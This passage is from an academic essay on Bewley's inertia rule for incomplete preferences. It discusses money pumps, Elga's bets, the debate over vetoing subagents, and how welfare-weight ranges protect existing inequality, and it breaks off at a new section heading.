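4. At the first, refusing (9.9, 3.9) might lead to (9.8, 3.8), which is worse, and can't lead to anything better. The cautious chooser accepts (9.9, 3.9).

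They have given up 0.1 for each person when they could have kept (10, 4) by refusing everything. But an inert chooser refuses all four offers, because none is better than (10, 4) at every weight. A chooser who knows their own rule also knows they will refuse the last offer, so they have no reason to fear ending up with (6.9, 8.9).

Gustafsson considers a reply of this kind, in which a person is certain how they will settle a later choice between unranked options. He answers that his case for caution does not depend on what the person expects, so it applies to them too. On his view, the inert chooser is irrational to turn down (7, 9) at the third offer, even though they are sure to turn down the fourth and will end up no worse off. That is hard to accept, because caution is a reason to avoid a bad result that might happen, and this chooser knows that it won't.

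He grants that his argument would fail if rationality required people to stick to their tie-breaking rule. He rejects this requirement because he thinks that only preferences among the options still available should guide a choice. A defender of inertia can't easily insist on it, since Bewley said that rationality permits inertia but doesn't require it. The defender can still say that people who reliably keep the status quo are safe from this pump, whether or not rationality requires them to do so. The pump works on people who accept a range of weights and have no settled way of choosing within it. They could escape the pump by adopting any of the three policies in the table, without narrowing the range.

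## What gains does the rule refuse?

An inert chooser never accepts a change that makes things worse overall, but may refuse two changes that would together make everyone better off. Suppose the status quo is (10, 4) and two proposals come up one after the other. A new road would leave the first person 3 worse off and the second 5 better off. A new school would leave the first person 5 better off and the second 3 worse off. With weights from 1/3 to 2/3, a change passes only if the gain is more than twice the loss, so the inertia rule refuses both. If their effects add up, building both would lead to (12, 6).

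| What the chooser accepts | Result | Value at w = 1/3 | Value at w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (10, 4) | 6 | 8 |
| Road only | (7, 9) | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| School only | (15, 1) | 5.67 | 10.33 |
| Both | (12, 6) | 8 | 10 |

Someone who uses a single weight can't make this mistake. At weight w, the road changes the value by 5 − 8w and the school changes it by 8w − 3. These changes add up to 2, so at least one of them is always positive. At w = 2/3, the chooser builds only the school, which is harsh on the second person but is the best choice at that weight. At weights between 3/8 and 5/8, the chooser builds both. The inert chooser refuses the road because it lowers the value at w = 2/3 and the school because it lowers the value at w = 1/3, even though no single weight makes both changes negative.

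There is no limit to how much an inert chooser can miss in this way. After fifty such pairs, each person has missed 100 units. With a wider range of weights, the rule refuses larger gains. If each project takes 3 units from someone, each person can lose out on up to 3 units per refused pair with weights from 1/3 to 2/3, and up to 6 with weights from 1/4 to 3/4. The proof that accepted moves can't lead back to something worse doesn't limit these missed gains, because it doesn't cover refused moves.

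### Elga's two bets

A well-known argument against imprecise probabilities has the same structure. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes someone who cares only about money and is about to be offered two bets, one after the other, on a claim such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person knows that both bets are coming and that they will learn nothing about the weather in between.

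Suppose this person puts the probability of rain anywhere from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Someone who applies the inertia rule to each bet separately refuses both, although accepting both would earn $5 whether or not it rains.

Elga holds that no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets, and admits that he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. Bewley would probably have agreed with him about the bets, since refusing both is a dominated plan. But Elga goes much further and concludes that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. He reaches this conclusion by rejecting every rule he can think of that allows a range of probabilities and still rules out refusing both bets.

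One such rule is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%, which means accepting both bets. Elga replies that if the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, it would be strange if it made a ticket that pays $100 if it rains worth exactly $45. Another rule is to narrow the range after each choice. A person who refuses bet A drops every probability below 60%, and then accepts bet B. But under this rule, putting on a rain poncho would make someone more confident that it will rain, even though they know that their clothes have no connection with the weather.

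That objection is weaker for welfare weights, since a society's earlier decisions might bear on how much each person should count. But narrowing has a different drawback there. A chooser who refuses the road would keep only weights of at least 5/8, then accept the school and arrive at (15, 1). The better-off person would gain 5 because the chooser had earlier declined to take 3 from them. At w = 1/3, this outcome is also worse than the status quo.

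Elga considers two more remedies. In the first, the person who refuses bet A also plans to accept bet B. In the second, each refusal is permissible but refusing both bets is irrational. He objects to both remedies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. She might be considering bet B after refusing bet A, or bet B might be the only bet she ever gets. Bet B has the same consequences either way, so Elga argues that rationality can't require her to accept it in the first situation and leave her free to refuse it in the second. He finds "Don't break plans!" no more plausible as a rule than "Don't break mirrors!" if breaking a plan doesn't bother her.

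Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes a rule that handles the two bets correctly, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that he thinks is harder to avoid. The two bets seem a good reason not to judge each offer in isolation. They are a weaker reason to give up probability ranges, because that step assumes that a refused offer should not influence what someone does next. Gustafsson relied on much the same idea when he called a refused option a sunk cost.

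### A committee with vetoes

AI alignment researchers came to this problem through a different model. As *Why Not Subagents* recounts, Wentworth argued in 2019 that if nobody can exploit a system with incomplete preferences, it works like a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can each veto any change.

For the welfare problem, a committee of two is enough. One member uses w = 1/3 and the other uses w = 2/3. They value the two proposals like this:

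| Proposal | Member with w = 1/3 | Member with w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | +2⅓ | −⅓ |
| School | −⅓ | +2⅓ |

Each member vetoes one proposal to avoid losing a third of a unit, which denies the other member a gain of 2⅓ units. If both gave up their vetoes, each would gain 2 units.

Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that capable members would find a way to do this. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs their conversation. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob form a small market and are offered two trades. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second. Nobody can pump money out of them, but they have passed up two free peppers. Soares's solution is that they accept both trades and Alice gives Bob one of the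 peppers.

Side payments like this can also make a single policy pass the inertia test by itself. Suppose the second person can transfer welfare to the first with none wasted. If they transfer 1.5 units when the road is built, its effects become −1.5 for the first person and +3.5 for the second, and the road passes. The transfer has to cover only part of the first person's loss.

If side payments are impossible, the members can sometimes agree in advance. Soares imagines an equal chance of two trades, one in which Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, and one in which Bob gains the million and Alice loses the dollar. Both would do well to promise to accept whichever trade comes up. Wentworth said this changed his view somewhat, but he maintained that many real markets and organisms never make such deals. Soares agreed that many existing systems are even worse at taking certain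 gains than at avoiding money pumps. He also granted that the members' utilities alone don't determine how to share the gains, so they need some common idea of what is fair.

### Trading away the vetoes

*Why Not Subagents* turns this into a general argument, using two people who have to share a pizza. Leaving out the worst and best toppings, their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
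| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. In the essay, they receive several random offers to swap the pizza they have for another. A simpler version has two possible histories, each with probability one half. Either they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, or they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni.

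John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. Their expected utilities are 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If they accepted both swaps, they would still get anchovy half the time but would get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half, which would raise David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2. Before they know which offer is coming, both therefore have a reason to sign a contract in which each gives up one veto.

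The same pattern appears in the welfare example. Building both the road and the school is better than (10, 4), but building the road alone is unranked against either. The essay calls such preferences strongly incomplete and argues that anyone who has them can gain by committing to a more complete ranking. It concludes that the only stable result is a ranking that a single utility function can represent.

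The contract, though, is good for both David and John only while neither knows who will lose. They get only one offer, and accepting it leaves one of them a unit worse off, whichever offer it is. With the road and the school, both projects go ahead and both people benefit.

This difference matters more if either the road or the school will come up, with equal probability, but never both. Agreeing to accept whichever comes up leads to (7, 9) or (15, 1). The average, (11, 5), is better than (10, 4) at every weight, but neither possible result is. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that this agreement is an improvement. Under its principle of Negative Dominance, one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that when preferences are incomplete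 over a rich enough range of outcomes, this principle conflicts with independence, the assumption about mixing gambles that Bewley used to derive his expected values. Someone who accepts the principle can't call this agreement better than (10, 4). They can still approve of the pizza contract, because pepperoni is better than mushroom for both people.

### Unequal chances and different beliefs

A simple exchange of vetoes may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose the offer is anchovy with probability 1/4 and pepperoni with probability 3/4. With vetoes, David expects 2.5 and John expects 1.25. If they accepted every offer, John would expect 2.5 but David only 2.25, so David wouldn't agree.

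The essay's solution is to randomise. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3, decided by a random draw when they sign the contract. They then get anchovy three-quarters of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. David expects 2.75 and John 1.5. Both would benefit from any probability between 1/6 and 2/3, so they still have to bargain over which one to use.

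This works only if David and John roughly agree on how likely each offer is. Suppose David puts the probability of the anchovy offer at 1/4 and John puts it at 3/4, so that each expects to be the one who usually gives way. David will sign only if his probability of giving up his veto is less than two-thirds of John's. John will sign only if David's probability is more than one and a half times John's, so no contract of this kind suits both. The essay states this assumption and suggests that bets or insurance might make a deal possible when beliefs differ.

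This assumption is fairly harmless for a single government that is unsure how to weigh people's welfare, because the government can apply every admissible weight to the same forecasts. But if the committee's members are political parties or the affected people themselves, they may well disagree about what will be proposed next.

Commenters on the essay also raised practical difficulties. Contracts can be expensive to make, and bargaining between rational people can fail when each has private information. One commenter imagined an entrepreneur offering a deal to residents who keep blocking each other's building projects, in which each resident gives up some vetoes with carefully chosen probabilities. Everyone would gain in theory, but given these difficulties it is not surprising that nobody has signed such a deal.

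### Is the veto just short-sighted?

In reply to the essay, Thornley argues that an agent can look ahead. If David and John have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy now and pepperoni later, they can see that making both swaps is better than keeping mushroom. The Caprice Rule then forbids them to settle for mushroom, without requiring them to rank anchovy against anything.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this reply with proofs. Petersen calls an agent opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proposes a decision rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any that no other such plan beat at an earlier step. An agent that follows this rule and knows all its future options always reaches an undominated outcome, even if it makes a new plan at every step. The result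 also holds when chance determines some of the steps, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A version of the rule that works backwards from the last decision doesn't need this condition. The proofs assume exact probabilities, so the incompleteness concerns only values, as it does with welfare weights.

Petersen also asks whether a long series of choices would gradually complete the agent's preferences. If surprises create further decisions but no new outcomes, the agent's choices stay as open as they were at the start. If new outcomes appear, options it has already passed up can settle some later choices. But when outcomes divide into groups, with two outcomes comparable exactly when they belong to the same group, Petersen finds that at least as many outcomes remain open to arbitrary choice as there are groups.

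Welfare distributions don't divide up in this way. For example, (10, 4) and (7, 9) aren't comparable with each other, but both are comparable with (8, 9), which is better than either. The limit therefore doesn't apply to welfare distributions. A more general result does apply, which is that choice between unranked options stays open if no other option is better than any of them.

Wentworth objected in the comments that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that picking one option today doesn't show that the agent would pick it again tomorrow. This disagreement matters to Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down, because the proposal needs the gaps in the systems' preferences to persist. It matters much less for public policy, where a government can carry out the plan it has chosen without disadvantage.

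In the road and school example, Petersen's rule excludes only building neither. A chooser who follows it might build both, just the road, or just the school, though either project alone is unranked against the status quo of (10, 4). The chooser would no longer miss a sure gain, but would lose the protection the inertia rule gave them. Only building both, which gives (12, 6), is better than the status quo at every weight, so an inert chooser who compares whole plans would choose that.

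Wentworth's main reply to Thornley was that people often don't know which trades are coming. Thornley answered that they can plan with probabilities. Suppose the chooser is deciding on the road and thinks someone will propose the school later with probability q. Accepting the road, and then the school if it comes up, changes the first person's expected welfare by −3 + 5q and the second's by 5 − 3q. If q is more than 1/7, this plan is better at every admissible weight than refusing both. At q = 1/2, for example, the expected changes are −0.5 and +3.5.

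That threshold is low. The plan passes the test even if q is only 1/5, yet four times out of five the first person loses 3 and gets nothing back. Someone who adopted the inertia rule to protect people from uncompensated losses may not want to rely on expected values.

Thornley also argued that a short-sighted agent has no reason to change its preferences after missing a gain, because it never learns that the gain was available. That may be true, but someone else can notice the missed gain. The essay mentions a designer, or evolution, shaping a short-sighted agent from outside. Voters could likewise look back over ten years of refused proposals and work out what they had lost.

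### Judging policies together

The most direct remedy is to vote on the road and the school as a single package. An inert chooser accepts the package, since both people gain 2. They don't need to predict anything if both projects have already been proposed, and they don't need to make a promise if both start at the same time. But they do need to know how the projects interact. If the road and the school compete for the same builders, for example, each person may gain less than 2, or nothing.

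Packages aren't necessary when each proposal affects a separate group of people. When proposals affect the same people, ten of them give 1,023 possible packages and twenty give more than a million, so someone has to decide which packages to consider.

Whoever assembles the package gains a good deal of influence. Suppose they add a third project that takes 1.5 from the first person and gives 0.5 to the second. The enlarged package leads to (10.5, 6.5), which is still better for both people than (10, 4), even though leaving out the third project would be better at every admissible weight. The chooser can catch this by also comparing each package with its smaller versions.

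This check fails if the addition is unranked. Adding a second road like the first leads to (9, 11), which passes against (10, 4) because the second person gains 7 and the first loses only 1. But (9, 11) is unranked against (12, 6), so dropping the second road isn't clearly better either. The mutual gain from the first pair of projects has partly offset the first person's loss from the second road, which would have failed alone, and the first person ends up worse off than at the start.

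If the proposals arrive at different times, the chooser could keep a list of refused proposals. When the school comes up, they would test it alone and together with each refused project they can still carry out. They would then find the road on the list and approve both. This requires good records and the ability to reopen old decisions, but no forecasts. It fails when an offer expires, as bet A does in Elga's example.

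### Sticking to a plan

If the second project isn't available yet, the chooser has to accept the first without it, which takes commitment as well as information. Suppose they build the road, expecting to build the school next year. A year later they are at (7, 9), and the school would take 3 from the second person and give 5 to the first. If they now treat (7, 9) as the status quo, they will refuse the school. Without commitment, a chooser who foresees this will also refuse the road, because it would leave them at (7, 9), and will stay at (10, 4).

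The inertia rule can supply the missing commitment if the status quo is the plan the chooser has adopted, as in Bewley's version for surprises. Dropping the school would then change the outcome from (12, 6) to (7, 9), so the first person would lose 5 and the second would gain 3. Neither outcome ranks above the other, so the chooser keeps the plan and builds the school.

Elga would object that a plan shouldn't matter if each option has the same consequences with or without it. But at (7, 9), neither building the school nor refusing it is unanimously better. A chooser who lets the plan decide never has to take an option they judge worse. Bewley claimed only that rationality permits inertia, and keeping to such a plan requires no stronger claim. Comparing whole plans would also have avoided the mistake in his insurance example.

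A government can't always rely on its successor to see things this way. The new government may take (7, 9) as its status quo and cancel the school, and the first person will have given up 3 and received nothing in return. The second person benefits from the cancellation, so they have good reason to argue for it. If the school comes first, the second person takes this risk instead, and their risk is greater because they would be left with 1. The government could reduce the risk by signing the contracts for both projects on the same day, or by compensating the person who loses first until the other project is finished.

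A chooser who uses the same weights every time needs neither foresight nor commitment. With equal weights, the road and the school each raise the value by 1, so the chooser accepts either whenever it comes up. But the chooser will also accept a long run of roads with no schools. Three roads would take (10, 4) to (1, 19), whereas an inert chooser would have refused the first.

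## Does the rule protect existing inequality?

How much inequality the inertia rule protects depends on how wide the range of weights is, and on how much less a unit of income matters to a rich person than to a poor one. The simplest case is also the most favourable to the status quo. Two people share a fixed income of 100, and each unit of income adds one unit of welfare, whoever gets it. If t units pass from the first person to the second, the value changes by

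(1 − w)t − wt = (1 − 2w)t.

This is positive when w is below 1/2 and negative when it is above. If the range of admissible weights extends to both sides of 1/2, every transfer in either direction is better at some weights and worse at others, so an inert chooser keeps whatever division already exists, from 50:50 to 100:0. This holds even if the range is only 0.49 to 0.51. If the range lies wholly below 1/2, say from 0.40 to 0.49, every transfer to the second person is better at every admissible weight, and the second person can end up with everything. Both results are extreme because the example assumes that a unit of income is worth as much to someone with 90 as to someone with 10.

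Suppose instead that welfare is the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to their welfare. If the first person has x and the second has 100 − x, the value of the division is

w log x + (1 − w) log(100 − x).

As x rises, this changes at the rate w/x − (1 − w)/(100 − x), which is zero at x = 100w. So the best division gives the first person 33.3 at w = 1/3 and 66.7 at w = 2/3. If their share is between those figures, it is the best share at some admissible weight, so no transfer can be unanimously better and the inert chooser keeps the division. If their share is above 66.7, the rate is negative at every admissible weight, so a small transfer to the second person is unanimously better. If it is below 33.3, a small transfer to the first person is unanimously better. With weights from 1/3 to 2/3, the chooser therefore keeps a 60:40 division but not a 90:10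 one.

### Where a 90:10 split ends up

Taking income from the first person is hardest to justify at w = 2/3. At that weight, a new share y is better than 90 only if y²(100 − y) is more than 90² × 10, or 81,000. This holds for y between about 35.4 and 90. But any share above 66.7 is dominated by a slightly smaller one, so the shares that are both undominated and unanimously better than 90 run from about 35.4 to 66.7. The first person may end up with up to twice the second person's income, or the second with up to 1.8 times the first's. The rule doesn't determine which of these shares to pick, so the chooser needs a second criterion.

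The first person can guard against a large transfer by proposing a modest one first. If they give up 20 units, the new status quo is 70:30, and a further move must satisfy y²(100 − y) > 147,000. The smallest share they can be left with then rises from 35.4 to 63.2.

Other ranges give different results:

| Range of w | First person's shares that the chooser keeps | Undominated improvements on 90:10 |
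|---|---|---|
| 1/2 only | 50 | 50 |
| 2/5 to 3/5 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 33.3 to 66.7 | 35.4 to 66.7 |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | 25 to 75 | 54.2 to 75 |
| 1/10 to 9/10 | 10 to 90 | none |

The width of the range of admissible weights determines how much inequality the rule protects. When welfare is the logarithm of income, the rule preserves income ratios up to the largest admissible ratio of weights, which is 2 to 1 in the third row, 3 to 1 in the fourth and 9 to 1 in the last. In larger groups too, if nobody may count for more than twice as much as anyone else, an inert chooser keeps a division exactly when nobody has more than twice anyone else's income.

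The amount of inequality the rule protects depends on how income affects welfare. If welfare is the square root of income rather than its logarithm, weights from 1/3 to 2/3 protect income ratios up to 4 to 1, or 80:20. Waste also protects inequality. If welfare is logarithmic and a quarter of any transfer is lost, the same weights protect ratios up to 2.67 to 1, whereas a chooser who always used equal weights would stop transferring at 1.33 to 1.

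The rule protects a 50:50 division as firmly as an unequal one, and it blocks many changes that would hurt a poor person, so it isn't biased towards the rich as such. With logarithmic welfare and weights from 1/3 to 2/3, a change that cuts one person's income by 10% passes only if it raises the other's by more than 23%. With equal weights, a rise of a little over 11% would be enough.

### The dispute over unanimity in politics

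Economists and political theorists had argued about a closely related rule long before Bewley. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only with near-unanimous approval. He reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, there must be some way to share the cost that leaves everyone better off.

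James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They compared the effort of reaching agreement with the harm people expect from decisions that others make against their wishes. Requiring unanimity removes the harm but makes agreement very hard to reach. They argued that people choosing a constitution, unsure which side they would later be on, would accept less than unanimity for everyday decisions, but that the constitution itself should have everyone's consent.

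Brian Barry objected in *Political Argument* (1965) that a unanimity rule favours whatever happens when people fail to agree. He imagined five passengers in a railway compartment with no sign about smoking. One smoker can decide for all five if people may smoke until everyone agrees to stop, and one objector can if nobody may smoke until everyone agrees to allow it. Requiring unanimity gives no reason to start from either default.

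Douglas Rae argued in 1969 that majority rule is better for someone who can't foresee their own position, and who minds being denied a change as much as having one imposed on them. Suppose five voters each independently have an even chance of favouring or opposing a proposal. Under unanimity, an opponent always gets their way, but a supporter does so only if the other four agree, which happens one time in sixteen. The result goes against any given voter 47% of the time, compared with 31% under majority rule. Supporters of unanimity can reply that an imposed loss is worse than a missed gain, but they need an argument for that, and one is harder to find when the person who misses the gain is poor.

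If each of the two people has a veto, which amounts to admitting every weight strictly between 0 and 1, even a 99:1 division survives. The inertia rule with weights from 1/3 to 2/3 protects existing inequality much less, since it takes at least 23.3 units from someone who has 90, whether or not they agree. Barry's objection still applies to the divisions that the range protects, and a wider range protects more of them. Wicksell recognised this difficulty in his own proposal, holding that a just tax presupposes a just distribution of property and income, which voting on taxes can't supply.

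### When efficiency can't decide

Asking what people would pay for a change does not always avoid arguments about weights. Mandler points out that a cost-benefit test can pass a wide range of pollution standards, and the same problem arises here. Suppose each of 1,000 residents would pay at most $20 for a slightly cleaner river but would want at least $60 to accept a slightly dirtier one. If each step in cleanliness costs $40,000, neither change passes the test.

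Mandler adds in the *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences* that economists usually get an answer by using the lowest valuations people report. Here they would value each step at $20,000 and let the river get dirtier to save $40,000. He concludes that the practice is biased against public goods.

The same indecision can affect a whole economy. An allocation of goods is efficient if no other allocation is a Pareto improvement on it. When people have wide ranges of acceptable trade-offs, many allocations, and sometimes all of them, are efficient, and a policy that shifts relative prices even slightly usually won't count as an improvement. This can happen even when the ranges are narrow. Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, considers people whose preferences vary with the time or setting of a decision. He counts one option as better for a person only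 if they sometimes choose it over the other and never do the reverse. A little variation between settings can then make every allocation efficient.

Mandler thinks governments can still change what they inherit. One of his proposals is to compensate people so that they can still make the trades they made before. If cheaper imports cut a textile worker's wage, for example, the compensation should let her work the same hours and buy what she used to buy. This doesn't require knowing how she ranks her options, and Mandler thinks that someone who can carry on as before has no credible objection to the change. Where such compensation isn't feasible, he proposes that the government limit price changes for households while firms face prices that reward efficient production.

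This would spare people sudden losses without blocking economic growth. But because it takes people's past trades as the floor, it guarantees a rich person's past consumption as well as a poor person's. It can reduce inequality only through how the government distributes the gains.

Mandler does compare people in a separate paper, where he adds up welfare across people whose preferences are incomplete. The resulting ranking is also incomplete, but far fewer allocations are optimal, and in some cases only one is. Policymakers don't have to supply the comparisons that people can't make themselves. This suggests that much of the deadlock comes from refusing to weigh one person against another, and less of it from people's doubts about their own trade-offs.

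### What agreement can settle when people are unsure

The weights might seem less arbitrary if they came from the rankings of the people affected. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) work out what this would require when each person follows Bewley's ranking. In their example, the French and British governments assess a European climate policy. The French consider any probability from 10% to 50% plausible for 4°C of warming, and the British any from 40% to 60%. Suppose a European policymaker must prefer whatever each government prefers at every probability it finds plausible. Danan and colleagues prove that, if the governments' interests differ enough and both count, the policymaker may use only probabilities that both find plausible, from 40% to 50%.

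The policymaker is then surer than either government. Say a sea wall costs each country 30 and saves it 100 if the warming happens, so it is worth building at any probability above 30%. The British want it and the French are undecided, but the policymaker finds it better at every probability from 40% to 50%, so the French doubts don't protect the status quo.

If the French range were 10% to 30%, the two ranges wouldn't overlap, and the policymaker would have to give one government no weight. To avoid this, Danan and colleagues apply the principle only to choices where both governments value the possible outcomes the same way. The policymaker may then use any probability from 10% to 60%. If she uses the whole range, the sea wall is unranked and an inert policymaker doesn't build it. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) notes the same drawback in an earlier welfare criterion, which also requires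 agreement under every belief between people's own and so leaves some policies unranked.

In both versions, social welfare is a weighted sum of the governments' welfare, but the theorems don't fix the weights. A dispute over how to divide income between two people is about those weights. The restricted principle also doesn't settle whether to make a pure transfer, because the two people want opposite outcomes.

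So far, someone who reserves judgment has no say. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, propose that if nobody considers one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. They test this with two politicians, Ann and Bob, and two possible states of the world. Under the status quo, both get 0. A reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in the first state, and the reverse in the second. Both accept any probability from 20% to 80% for the first state. At 80%, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, and at 20%, Bob does, so neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform.

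Under the proposed principle, because neither Ann nor Bob can call the status quo at least as good as the reform, society can't either. Yet the reform leaves them 40 worse off in total whichever state occurs, and the status quo is better at every probability they accept and every weight on Ann from 1/3 to 2/3. Ann and Bob agree only because each relies on a different probability. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if people share the same range of probabilities and their interests differ enough, respecting this kind of agreement means counting only one person's interests.

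Two later results show that agreement is a fragile basis for social choice. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) models people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. A planner who respects every unanimous preference must completely ignore someone's preferences unless there is a probability distribution that everyone finds most plausible. If the French found 45% most plausible and the British 46%, the planner would have to ignore one of them, however similar their views were otherwise.

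Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. If society respects their reserved judgments, then for every combination of tastes they find plausible, its criteria must include some weighted sum of those tastes. The planner can't discard any combination, so the more doubts people have, the fewer options the planner can rank, and the fewer changes an inert planner will make.

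### Who pays for the planner's caution?

Bewley's theory is easiest to accept for someone who decides about their own money. An investor who refuses a bet relies on her own range of probabilities and bears the whole result herself. But when a planner keeps a 65:35 division instead of equalising it, the second person bears the result of the planner's caution, missing a 43% rise in income so that the first can avoid a 23% cut.

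Repetition makes the difference larger. Over a lifetime, the investor refuses some bets she would have won and others she would have lost. Suppose a planner considers ten proposals, each of which would give one person 5 units of welfare and take 3 from the other. If the admissible weights on each person's welfare run from 1/3 to 2/3, an inert planner refuses all ten. If five would have helped each person, both miss gains of 25 and avoid losses of 15, which is wasteful but treats them equally. If all ten would have helped the second person, that person misses 50 and the first keeps 30. In a very unequal society, proposals to redistribute income would mostly help the same people, so those people usually miss out when the planner refuses.

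The analogy with the investor would be closer if people didn't yet know which position they would occupy, as Buchanan and Tullock imagined. But someone who had an equal chance of being either person and maximised their expected welfare would weight both equally. That would leave only one admissible weighting, so the inertia rule would not apply.

A planner who settles on a single weight also imposes burdens on other people. If the first person should count double, a planner who uses equal weights wrongs that person by moving from 66.7:33.3 to 50:50. Every method of choosing carries this risk. Inertia is distinctive because its errors fall on whoever would have gained from a change, and the planner can often predict who that will be.

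People who benefit from the status quo also have an easier case to make. The first person doesn't have to show that a 75:25 division is fair, only that nobody can rule out a weight of 3/4 on their own welfare. Raising the top of the range from 2/3 to 3/4 lets them keep 75 instead of 66.7. Since a single admissible weight is enough to block a change, people who benefit from the status quo have good reason to prolong the argument about weights.

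Caution doesn't have to favour the status quo. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes epidemiologists who must advise a prime minister on whether to lock down the population or let it reach herd immunity. If the experts don't all agree, the choice follows the worst-case rule, which gives no preference to the policy already in place. In the division of 100 with logarithmic welfare, this rule selects 50:50 from any starting point. Whenever one person has more than half, the least favourable admissible weight counts the poorer person double, so the worst case improves as the shares get closer.

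### A narrower range

With logarithmic welfare, narrowing the range of admissible weights to between 0.45 and 0.55 makes 55:45 the most unequal division that the rule can keep. But the range was supposed to contain every weight that the planner couldn't rule out by argument. A planner who narrows it further just to get a more equal result can't justify that choice to the person who loses by it.

Ruling out only some of the weights is easier to defend. People who disagree about how much extra weight a poorer person deserves may still agree that nobody should count for more because they are richer. At 60:40, that restriction limits the first person's weight to between 1/3 and 1/2. The division no longer survives, and the undominated improvements give the first person between 40 and 50. If the same restriction applies to whichever person is richer, only 50:50 survives in the end. The range of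 weights then changes with the distribution, but it can't create a money pump because equal weights are always admissible.

This remedy works only with both the moral premise and the assumption that income matters less to the rich. In the first example, where welfare rose in step with income, the restriction would leave even 90:10 in place, because at equal weights a transfer does not change the total.

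### A fairer starting point

The planner could also keep the full range of weights but set incomes at 50:50 before applying the inertia rule. With logarithmic welfare and costless transfers, a very unequal society doesn't need this step, since the rule already abandons 90:10. The step matters for a division such as 60:40, which the rule would keep, but it is hard to justify there because every division from 33.3:66.7 to 66.7:33.3 is best at some admissible weight. Choosing 50:50 as the fair start treats equal weights as special among the admissible ones. If there is a good argument for doing so, the planner could use it to narrow the range directly.

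The starting point matters most when transfers can't pass the test, either because welfare rises in proportion to income or because too much is lost in the transfer. The existing division then largely determines who ends up with what, and the case for correcting it before applying the rule is strongest.

Even a fair start doesn't guarantee a fair result. Suppose two people start with incomes of 50 each, and five successive changes each cut the first person's income by 10% and raise the second's by 24%. With logarithmic welfare and weights from 1/3 to 2/3, every change passes, and the incomes end up at about 29.5 and 146.6, a ratio of five to one. The inertia rule would then accept a transfer back to the first person, but only if someone proposed it.

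## Does the status quo deserve its privilege?

A planner who finds incomes divided 60:40 could keep that division or move to 50:50 or 45:55. With logarithmic welfare and weights from 1/3 to 2/3, these three divisions are unranked. Under the inertia rule, the planner keeps 60:40 because it already exists, and would have kept 50:50 if that had existed instead. The person with 40 may fairly ask why history should decide how income is divided.

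### The reversal test

People who resist change may simply be biased towards what they know. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to check. Suppose doctors could safely and cheaply raise everyone's intelligence. Many people expect this to do more harm than good, because people might get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons. But most of them would also oppose lowering everyone's intelligence. They must then believe that the present level is a local optimum, from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. A quantity that can take many values usually has few local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if we were at one. Bostrom and Ord therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who rejects both changes. If that person can't explain why the present level is best, or why it is better not to move, we have reason to suspect bias.

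Some people can meet this burden. For example, making everyone four inches taller would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so people can reasonably oppose it without thinking our present height is ideal. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to meet the burden, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

An inert planner at 60:40 refuses to move to either 59:41 or 61:39 because neither would be better at every admissible weight. This looks like the same pattern, but the planner passes Bostrom and Ord's test as they worded it. The test is for people who think both changes would be bad, and this planner doesn't believe that either would make things worse overall. The refusal also doesn't depend on 60:40 happening to be the best division. With this range of weights, the rule keeps a third of all possible divisions,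 and it allows a move to one of those from any other.

This explains why the planner may keep 60:40, but it also permits them to choose 50:50. Mandler answers that keeping the status quo protects people from harmful series of choices. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, points out that this defends a policy by its good effects rather than by anything in the status quo worth preserving. A planner who always used equal weights would get the same protection but would move to 50:50.

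The test can still reveal when people are using unranked options as an excuse. At 60:40, someone who says that a transfer of 1 unit to the poorer person is unranked should say the same about a transfer of 1 unit to the richer person. If they welcome the second transfer, they aren't using the range of weights they claim. Bostrom and Ord would also apply the test to redistribution, asking people who want neither more nor less of it why the present amount is right.

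### The poisoned water supply

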